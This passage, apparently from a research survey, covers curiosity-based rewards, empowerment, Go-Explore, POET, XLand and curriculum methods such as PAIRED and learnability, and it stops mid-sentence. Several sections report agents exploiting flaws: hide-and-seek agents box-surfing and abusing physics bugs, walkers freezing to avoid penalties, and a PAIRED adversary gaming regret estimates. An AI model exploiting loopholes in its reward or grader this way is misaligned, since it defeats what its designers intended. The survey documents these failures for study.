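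Schmidhuber later described the same thing in terms of compression. A program stores its whole history in as few bits as it can, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a better description. A string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits to store digit by digit. If "repeat 01 five hundred times" takes 50 bits, the program gets a reward of 950 for finding the pattern. It gets no reward for a random string, which it can't shorten, or for a pattern it already knows.

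Learning progress is probably the most attractive definition of curiosity in the field, but it is hard to compute. The agent has to measure its prediction error before and after learning, and the difference may be tiny compared with the noise in the measurement. Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure learning progress in 2017. A year later, "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" described such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. These difficulties are partly why cruder rewards based on prediction error became so popular.

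### Rewarding control

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later observation S′ reveals about the action A, given the current state s. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity, treating the action as the signal sent and the later observation as the signal received.

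Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right, and bumping into a wall leaves it where it is. In an open room the four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corridor it can move left, move right or stay put, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. At a dead end it can only back out or stay put, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An agent rewarded for empowerment would tend to leave dead ends for open rooms, however often it had visited the rooms before.

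Measurements of an agent's control depend on how many steps they cover. Belikov describes a world in which an agent makes two binary choices, and the final observation shows only whether they differed. An observer who knows only one of the choices learns nothing about the result, so one-step measurements add up to zero, even though the two choices together control one bit. Longer horizons capture this joint control, but the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. Practical systems therefore train an inverse model, much like the one Pathak and colleagues used, and reward the agent when its action is easy to work out from the result but hard to guess beforehand.

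*Diversity Is All You Need*, a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues usually known as DIAYN, rewards behaviours for being distinguishable. At the start of each trial the computer draws a random label z, called a skill, and gives it to the agent. A second network, q, then tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits:

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With four equally likely skills, the agent earns nothing in a state where the network gives every label the same probability, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits where it gives the correct label a probability of 1. In a building with four corridors, the agent could earn the full 2 bits by learning to walk down a different corridor for each label. DIAYN also rewards varied actions within each skill.

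The formula does not require the skills to be useful or to take the agent far. It also discourages two skills from ending in the same place, although people often want several ways of doing one job. Belikov suggests splitting the label into two parts, one recognisable from the route and the other from the destination. He adds that DIAYN has no way to decide which skill to use when.

### Montezuma's Revenge

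Researchers have tested most of these rewards on old Atari video games. In many of the games, points come often enough that an agent can learn from the score alone. A few hard games give points so rarely that random play almost never earns any, so they show whether an exploration bonus helps. Researchers can also measure progress independently of the agent's own reward by counting the points it earns and the rooms it reaches.

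The most famous is Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects treasure in an underground pyramid. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to score the first points the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) puts the minimum at about 75 actions. The first level has 24 rooms, most of them full of traps.

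| Method | Year | Average score | Uses knowledge of the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, a standard deep-learning agent | 2015 | 0 | No |
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,700 | No |
| Average human player | – | 4,753 | – |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 | No |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | 43,763 | No |
| Go-Explore without reloading | 2020 | 97,728 | Yes |
| Go-Explore with reloading | 2020 | 1,731,645 | Yes |

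In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' novelty bonus improved both an agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge and the number of rooms it explored. The agent reliably got through 15 rooms with the bonus but barely left the start without it. Agents trained with random network distillation, a later bonus from Burda and colleagues, often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. They still tended to fail at a puzzle near the end, where the player needs two keys for the last two doors and must avoid using them on easier doors. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans.

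The zero at the top of the table makes the early failure look slightly worse than it was. Burda and colleagues note that a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. They also note that later agents with much more experience reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method; curiosity mattered most above that score.

### Why Go-Explore did so much better

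Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, blamed the remaining failures on the way intrinsic reward runs out. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the western one, then wander into the eastern one by chance and use up all the novelty there. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers reward, but the path to it no longer does, and the agent may have forgotten the way. The paper calls this *detachment*. A related problem, *derailment*, occurs when the random actions an agent takes to explore stop it from getting back to a promising place.

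Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats a simple cycle:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the route to each.

The 2019 version of Go-Explore shrinks the screen to a grey image 11 pixels wide and 8 high, and treats matching images as the same place. It returns to a place by reloading a saved state of the game. A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes under slightly random conditions, so the final agent does not depend on reloading.

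One objection to Go-Explore is that reloading makes the problem easier. To address this, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, tested a version that has to play its way back to each place, and it still averaged 97,728 points. However, this version used knowledge of the game to define places, including the explorer's position, the room and the keys held. With both reloading and this knowledge, the average score passed the human world record of 1.2 million.

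In the same paper, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same definition of places as Go-Explore found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. So remembering places and returning to them let Go-Explore find rewards that the bonus alone could not. But much of the record score on Montezuma's Revenge came from people telling the algorithm which differences between screens matter, just as the designer of a novelty search has to choose how to describe behaviour.

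*Never Give Up* (2020) tackled fading rewards within the reward itself. It multiplies two kinds of novelty:

reward = episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), L)

Episodic novelty compares the current state with others from the same game. Its memory starts empty in each game, so a familiar room can earn a reward again. The lifelong novelty α comes from random network distillation, and it can multiply the episodic reward by up to L but never reduce it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the method with the first positive score on Pitfall, an even harder game, without privileged information.

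Agent57, a successor from the same year, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021). Ecoffet and colleagues object that its tests were mostly deterministic and so easier than the field's standard tests, which randomly repeat some of the player's actions.

### Agents with nothing but curiosity

In most of these experiments, the agent also received the game's points. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the points from 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded the agent only for prediction error. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent could score well just by trying to stay alive.

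The curious agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used random features. In Breakout, the agent learned to keep hitting bricks because the pattern of remaining bricks became more complicated and harder to predict. It avoided losing because losing returned it to the opening screen, which it could already predict. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels and defeated some of the bosses. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, their rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

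The random network paper reports a similar result for Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained without any points from the game consistently found more than half of its rooms, and one run found 21.

These results are striking, but a random player is a weak baseline, and some curious agents did worse than it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity tends to raise the score because game designers arrange their levels so that progress brings new things to see. In a warehouse or a hospital, progress may not bring anything new to see, so the results may not generalise to such places. Even within the study, adding a television whose channels the agent could change greatly slowed its learning in a maze.

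Evidence is mixed on whether curious agents learn skills they can use elsewhere. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using curiosity alone. After further curiosity training on the second level, it travelled an average of 466 units there, compared with 400 for an agent trained only on that level. On the third level, it averaged 319 units without further training but only 98 after more curiosity training, because it kept reaching an obstacle it could not pass and saw little new on the way. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

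### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Later methods often reuse parts of earlier ones. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses the same prediction error to train a model of the world and to reward the agent. It outperformed random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares people with agents that use two rewards it describes as state of the art, NovelD and APT. NovelD gives a large reward for moving from familiar states to new ones, and measures novelty with random network distillation. APT rewards an agent for visiting states that are widely spread across an abstract representation.

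*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the random target network so that its outputs are drawn from a normal distribution instead of being fixed, which makes the bonus more consistent and easier to analyse mathematically. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although similar states may well have similar distributions. Compression progress is also still being studied, as the title of *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) indicates.

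Belikov argues in a September 2026 research agenda that a single formula is unlikely to be enough, and that each reward should make up for the others' weaknesses. For example, DIAYN can produce distinct skills that all stay near the starting point, and a novelty reward would push them outwards. Empowerment over longer periods could then help the agent choose among the skills.

One of the three experiments he proposes places agents in a predator–prey world where every action uses energy, to see whether scarcity stops them from settling into useless habits. Another connects many small learning modules, each with its own intrinsic reward but with no reward for the network as a whole, to see whether the modules take on different roles.

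In the third experiment, a low-level agent first explores, rewarded for a mixture of learning progress, prediction error and diversity. A high-level agent then sets targets for it, and the low-level agent earns a reward for each step that brings it closer to the current target. Belikov has not yet reported results from any of the three experiments, so the case for combining rewards is based for now on the known weaknesses of using them separately.

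## How can training environments be generated without end?

Combining intrinsic rewards does little for an agent that has nothing left to learn in its environment. New environments can keep it learning, and they also make memorising less useful. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon et al., 2026) shows a simulated robot that finds the fridge in one flat but fails to reach it from the same starting point after the furniture has moved.

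A robot trained in a thousand different flats can't rely on a memorised route and would do better to learn how to search. The hope is that endless environments will teach agents general skills in the same way. DeepMind (2021) described the goal as agents that can "react to completely new conditions". Building thousands of worlds by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

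### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that generates problems and trains agents to solve them in the same run. The paper tests it on a two-legged walker that has to cross courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground in a two-dimensional simulation. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting or using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

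Every course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. POET starts with a single pair, flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutation.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course with random changes, such as making the gaps 0.4 units wider.
2. **Minimal criterion.** POET tests a walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours those least like earlier courses.
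3. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The main experiment kept up to 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones.

Wang and colleagues then took some of the hard courses POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on tall stumps. The walkers had learned to move forward and freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. This is another case of deception, because trying to jump would have lowered their scores at first.

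Wang and colleagues also tried starting walkers on flat ground and raising the obstacles step by step towards a target course, using as much computation as POET had used to solve that course. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the harder ones.

Transfer seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, the walker on flat ground shuffled along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. After 775 rounds on the new course, POET copied the improved walker back to the flat course. It eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for a crouching walker with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

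The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the test courses were ones it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course someone else chooses. It also produces specialists, each suited to its own course, rather than one general walker.

### When the generator runs out

The original POET represented each obstacle course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, so it could only produce variations on the same few obstacles. After about 20,000 rounds, it had almost stopped producing new challenges it could solve.

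*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced those numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can grow during the run, so in principle it can produce ground of any shape. But the courses no longer had stump heights to compare, so there was no obvious way to measure how different two of them were.

To solve this, they ranked all the walkers on each course and treated two courses as different if the rankings differed. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there but first among tall stumps. This measure needs no information about stumps or gaps. On the original type of course, it took about 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

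With both changes, POET kept producing and solving new courses for 60,000 rounds, although the pace slowed slightly after 30,000. A run of this length took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, compared with about 10 days on 256 cores for the 25,200 rounds of the original experiments. Wang and colleagues expect even the improved version to run out of new courses eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

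### Opponents that keep learning

An improving opponent is another source of new problems, and the designer doesn't have to generate obstacle courses. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could grab objects and lock them in place.

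The hiders earned one point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, and nobody scored during that time. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. The table shows the strategies that appeared, with approximate numbers of games. The last number comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

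| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early games | Both | Chasing and running away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and locking it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Using a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing onto a box and "surfing" it to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building |

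Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Box surfing worked because an agent could push itself along even when its feet were off the ground, and if it held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too.

They list box surfing among the agents' exploits of small flaws in the simulation. Packt Hub also reports that hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders that were not penalised for leaving the play area took a box and ran away with it endlessly. OpenAI says that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

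The last two strategies in the table therefore depend on a bug. Box surfing was inventive, but seekers that used it had learned something about this simulator that would be useless in a real room. Someone who judged the experiment by the number of new strategies would still count it as progress.

Baker and colleagues tested what the agents had learned on five other tasks in the same simulator. In three of them, agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than both agents trained with curiosity and agents with no earlier training. In one of the other two, building a shelter around an object, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders often build shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily.

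They also doubt that more games in the same arena would produce a seventh strategy. Reducing the random variation between arenas led to fewer strategies, so competition alone did not produce all the variety. Agents took 34 hours of training to reach the fourth strategy in the standard setup, and they never reached it when each learning update used a quarter as much experience or less.

### XLand and AdA

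POET and hide-and-seek keep the agent's goal fixed, but XLand, a simulated 3D environment from DeepMind, varies it too. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) build each task from a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is the terrain and the starting positions of the objects and players. The game gives every player a goal made of simple relations, such as being near, being on, seeing or holding something, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

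One such goal is "Hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". Another is "Don't let the opponent see me", which turns the game into hide-and-seek. A player earns one point for each step its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

Unlike POET, XLand trains each agent on many tasks and gives it the current goal as an input. Many randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. The system therefore runs each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It keeps the task if the agent reliably beats the random player but has not yet mastered it. Stooke and colleagues report that ordinary training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not produce a broadly capable agent.

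The agents were trained in five generations, each learning partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the test tasks, including every one that people could do. It could play Capture the Flag, which was not among the 700,000 games it trained on. When it didn't know how to reach a goal, it often moved things around until it recognised that the goal was met.

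Scoring one point out of 900 is a low standard. On a separate set of hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible score. A better sign of general skill is that about 30 minutes of extra training greatly improved its performance on new tasks, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA (Adaptive Agent) and XLand 2.0, a richer version of XLand with *production rules* that make objects change or combine under certain conditions. AdA can attempt the same task several times. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can find out which objects combine in one attempt and use that knowledge in the next. The aim was for an agent to adapt within a few attempts, on a human timescale, without further training of its network.

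Hughes and colleagues say that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks were not rich enough and the neural network was too small. These problems need different solutions, since a better task generator won't help a network that is too small to learn new skills. The plateau also suggests that 25 billion task variants can contain much less variety than you would expect from their number.

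### A new environment or only a new task?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim to be adding environments when they are only adding tasks. It defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions are available, what each action does, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a test for success.

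A robot vacuum has a new task when it is told to clean the kitchen first, and a new environment when the floor is made so slippery that its wheels skid, because the same actions then have different results. Zhang and colleagues expect an agent that has only seen one set of rules to fail when the rules change, however many tasks it has practised.

A difference between two environments also has to be one that the agent could notice:

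difference(E, E′) = the largest value, over all test policies π, of D(experience of π in E, experience of π in E′)

Here "experience" means the sequence of observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D is a distance between two probability distributions. If the difference is zero, those tests do not distinguish the two environments, even if their code is completely different. The result depends on the length of the test. For example, in a test of 50 steps, a door that opens on the hundredth push looks the same as a wall.

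On a strict reading of this definition, much of XLand's variety is in its tasks. Its worlds are starting conditions and its games are goals, while the controls and physics stay the same. Different opponents do change what happens after an agent acts, and so do AdA's production rules.

The definition is useful, but the formula doesn't specify how large a difference must be to matter. A generator that merely renamed every action would produce a difference above zero, so someone still has to judge whether the new rules are worth learning.

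### Worlds written as code

For a language-model agent, an environment is often a set of software tools, and programs can now generate new environments. Zhang and colleagues give two examples: EnvScaler, which varies the tools and the rules for using them, and AutoEnv, which generates worlds with different rules to measure how well agents cope with the change. They class a third system, InfiniteWeb, as a task generator.

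Other systems generate whole 3D worlds. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) uses a coding agent, SimCoder, to build scenes in Unreal Engine 5 from a written description or a picture. A program checks whether objects overlap, float or lie out of bounds. A model that can interpret images then compares screenshots with the description. In one example, SimCoder built a container maze that had five collisions and no clear way through. It then removed the surplus containers and saved the method for later scenes.

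Agents based on language models then practise navigating these scenes. After each round, SimCoder uses their success rates to adjust the next scenes, making them harder where success has levelled off and easier where the agents are stuck. In the main comparison, the agent learned by accumulating written rules from its experience.

Training in a fixed environment raised the agent's success rate by 22 percentage points over an untrained agent's, and adapting the scenes raised it by another 18, for a total gain of 40. In a separate experiment, training in generated scenes also helped agents on navigation benchmarks they had not seen, and more varied scenes helped more.

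These are some of the most direct measurements of what generated worlds add, but they all concern navigation. In navigation, a program can check success by measuring the distance to the target, and a map of the walkable ground guarantees that a route exists. Many other tasks have no check this simple, and agents may be able to exploit whatever grader is used instead.

### Are the generated worlds valid?

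A coding agent needs help to build usable worlds reliably. On nine test scenes, SimCoder's overall quality score was 0.16 out of 1 without special tools, 0.45 with them, and 0.55 when it could also revise its work after each check.

Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest overall of the four models tested, scored at least 0.98 for avoiding collisions when it built from text or edited an existing scene, but 0.86 when it had to follow a reference image. It scored only about 0.6 for matching the description, so a physically sound scene often differed somewhat from the one requested. This mismatch matters if the generator is supposed to target a particular weakness in the agent.

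Yeo and colleagues ran into both problems when they had a language model rearrange a flat to make navigation harder. The model once proposed moving a chair to a spot where it would have hit the bed, so their program moved the chair towards that spot in small steps and stopped before the collision. The model could also misjudge the effect of a move, for example by shifting a sofa without creating the intended narrow passage, so they showed it a picture of the result and let it try again.

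They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so newer models may need less correction. They had not yet trained an agent in the rearranged flats, so it is unclear whether the changes help it learn.

Checks like these catch bad furniture arrangements, but they would probably miss a flaw like box surfing, which appears only when an agent acts in the world. When a generator produces thousands of worlds, any of them could have such a flaw, and people can't watch agents play in all of them.

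### Learned world models

A *world model* is a forward model, like those in curiosity methods. It can replace a hand-programmed simulator if its predictions are good enough. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an interactive world from a text prompt in real time and can keep it consistent for a few minutes.

DeepMind has also placed SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model, in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 can navigate and solve problems in several 3D worlds, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at NYU, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had failed. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode", and said the real world is harder than video games in some ways and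 easier in others.

Learned models can cover a wider range of worlds than hand-written generators, but they are harder to control and check. Yeo and colleagues chose a conventional simulator over a system like Genie because a text prompt cannot precisely control where each object goes. Errors are also harder to remove from a learned model. An engineer who discovers box surfing in a conventional simulator can change the rule that allows it, but a learned model has no single line of code to correct. An agent that trains inside one may learn to exploit the model's errors.

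## How does such a system choose the next task?

Even if every generated world is sound, an agent would learn nothing from most of them and has time to practise in only a few. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* that if tasks are chosen at random from N and the agent is ready to learn only one, it needs N times as much practice to see that task as often as if it practised nothing else.

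The system needs a rule for picking tasks that are worth learning. Its proxy for whether a task is worth learning may be the agent's success rate, regret or learning progress, or a language model's judgement.

### Success rates

The simplest rule is to practise tasks that the agent sometimes manages. A designer might skip every task with a success rate below 10% or above 90%, much as POET rejected courses that were too hard or too easy. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a smoother version called *learnability*:

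learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task. A high p gives the agent more successes to learn from, and a high 1 − p leaves it more room to improve. A task scores 0 if the agent always or never solves it, 0.09 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, if it succeeds half the time. By default, the program tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains the agent on a mix of these and new random levels. It repeats the search as the agent improves.

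However, a middling success rate may not depend on skill. Kanitscheider and colleagues give an example from the video game Minecraft, where a player can collect jungle planks only if they start in a jungle. If 20% of games start there, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time. The task's learnability stays at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

Guessing a coin toss would score even higher, staying at the maximum of 0.25 throughout training. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that learnability is the variance of the agent's results, and luck also makes results vary. Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in how the environment responds.

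### Regret

Another rule compares the agent with the best possible performance:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to build mazes. In *unsupervised environment design*, the designer leaves some features of the environment open, such as where the walls go, and a program sets them to suit the agent. The program is rewarded for regret, which is zero in an impossible maze because no agent can do well there. This removes the incentive to wall off the goal that the program would have if it were rewarded whenever the agent failed.

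The best achievable return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent to estimate it. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants to train, the *antagonist* is the second agent, and the *adversary* is a network that builds the mazes. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary places the starting point, the goal and the walls.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
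3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives it with a minus sign.

Suppose faster solutions score higher, and the antagonist scores 0.9 on an easy maze and 0.6 on a hard one. If the protagonist scores 0 on both, regret is 0.9 on the easy maze and 0.6 on the hard one. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to find a harder one once the protagonist learns to solve it.

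Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In the two hardest, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that was rewarded when they failed did so in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never reached the goal.

### What the guarantee requires

PAIRED also has a theoretical guarantee. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the protagonist's policy π solves this problem:

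minimise over π: the largest regret(π, θ) over all environments θ

The guarantee that no other policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall requires a *Nash equilibrium*, in which none of the three networks can do better by changing alone. The adversary and antagonist must also be unable to do better by changing together. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents at once may never reach this point.

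Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent with a small worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible if two conditions hold. A single policy must be able to succeed in every solvable environment, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. Without such conditions, an agent can have a small worst-case regret and still fail in a solvable environment.

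If successes earn 8 to 10 points and failures 0 to 1, the gap is 7 and the condition holds. If successes instead earn 2 to 10 points, the gap is only 1. A policy might then fail where success is worth 2 points in order to avoid losing 8 points by being slow elsewhere.

The estimate of regret can also be wrong. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED's adversary often exploited differences between the two agents in a car-racing game. It produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, which earned it a reward without giving the protagonist a suitably hard track to learn from.

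### Replaying useful levels

A program can also choose among random levels instead of learning to build them. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method, PLR, that stores levels and replays the ones that seem to have most left to teach. It judges this from errors in the agent's own predictions:

error = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

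V is the return the agent predicts from a given state, and γ is the discount factor. An agent that predicts 0.2, receives no reward and then predicts 0.7 has an error of about 0.5 if γ is close to 1. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the rule for choosing a stored level:

chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × chance based on score + ρ × chance based on staleness

Staleness is the time since the agent last played the level, and ρ sets how much it counts. Including staleness keeps the program from relying on old scores. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, PLR combined with the previous leading method raised test returns by more than 76% over standard reinforcement learning.

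In the car-racing paper, Jiang and colleagues changed PLR to give it a guarantee like PAIRED's. Their version scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on replayed levels. The agent plays new random levels only so that the program can score them.

Learning from random levels weakens the guarantee, although discarding that experience seems wasteful. If a fraction p of training uses levels chosen for high regret, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of returns. With p = 0.5 and returns between 0 and 1, the excess can be as large as 1, so any agent would satisfy the guarantee.

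ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret. POET mutates its courses in a similar way, but ACCEL trains one general agent and needs only a single desktop graphics processor.

*MAESTRO* (2023) extends the approach to two-player games by choosing the opponent and the environment together. It keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each opponent (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). The opponent and environment that are each toughest on average may not be the toughest pair.

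### Problems with measuring regret

Researchers can calculate exact regret only in the simplest tasks, and recent papers such as *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still try to improve the estimates. A common estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on a task minus its average return. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) warn in *OMNI* that this can favour random tasks over learnable ones. For example, a slot machine that pays 1 on a tenth of pulls has an estimated regret of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 however long the agent practises, although its true regret is zero because no policy can do better.

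Rutherford and colleagues tested two popular estimates with a simulated robot that navigates by laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across the range of success rates. One estimate, based on the highest return so far, did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already solved. Much of the training therefore took place on levels where the robot had little left to learn.

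They also tried a score close to true regret, the robot's failure rate on levels they knew were solvable. This worked about as well as learnability, and both produced more reliable robots on the hardest levels than PLR or ACCEL did. Without the solvability check, the same score did badly because impossible levels have a failure rate of 100%. The results supported the theory behind regret but not the usual ways of estimating it.

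An agent can stop improving even when its regret is measured exactly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes *irreducible* regret, which can arise when an agent can't tell two levels apart. For example, two rooms might look identical, but one has a prize behind the left door and the other has it behind the right. An agent that gets one try wins half the time across the two rooms, so its average regret stays at half the prize.

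*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that an adversary may end up offering only levels like these, even though the agent could still improve on other levels. With the paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, the agent keeps learning after the standard method stalls.

### Learning progress

Learning progress avoids some of these traps because it rewards improvement rather than room for improvement. Kanitscheider and colleagues, at OpenAI, kept two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task:

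learning progress = |fast average − slow average|

The fast average follows recent results and the slow one lags behind. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, learning progress is the difference, 0.2. For jungle planks, both averages eventually settle at 0.2, so learning progress falls to about zero. The averaging window must be long enough to smooth out chance but short enough to catch recent changes.

The formula counts declines in performance as well as improvements, so the agent also practises a task again when it starts to forget it. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned much of what it knew.

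The agent had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. When it practised items chosen by learning progress and received a bonus for exploration, it could obtain 82 of them more than 5% of the time, compared with 17 when it practised items at random without the bonus. Some of the gain came from the bonus, which also helped when the items were chosen at random. Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run per method, because they found little variation between runs and each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

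*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) found that an automatically chosen sequence of Minecraft tasks worked about as well as a five-step sequence designed by hand. An agent that trained only on the last task made no progress.

Learning progress doesn't distinguish valuable skills from trivial ones, which is its characteristic weakness. Zhang and colleagues imagine a robot that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. It may really be improving at each arrangement, so the measurement is correct, but the robot never moves on to other tasks.

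The measure can also miss a valuable task. An agent that has learned to handle delicate objects may be close to being able to peel an egg, but its success rate on that task stays at zero until it first succeeds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could recognise that such an agent is nearly ready.

### Asking a language model

Zhang and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law affects every hand-written measure of interestingness. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, might produce many solutions that differ only superficially. Their alternative, OMNI, uses a *model of interestingness*, a language model that judges which tasks people would find worth learning next. They hope the model has learned a sense of what is worthwhile from the large amount of human writing in its training data.

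They tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with three sets of tasks:

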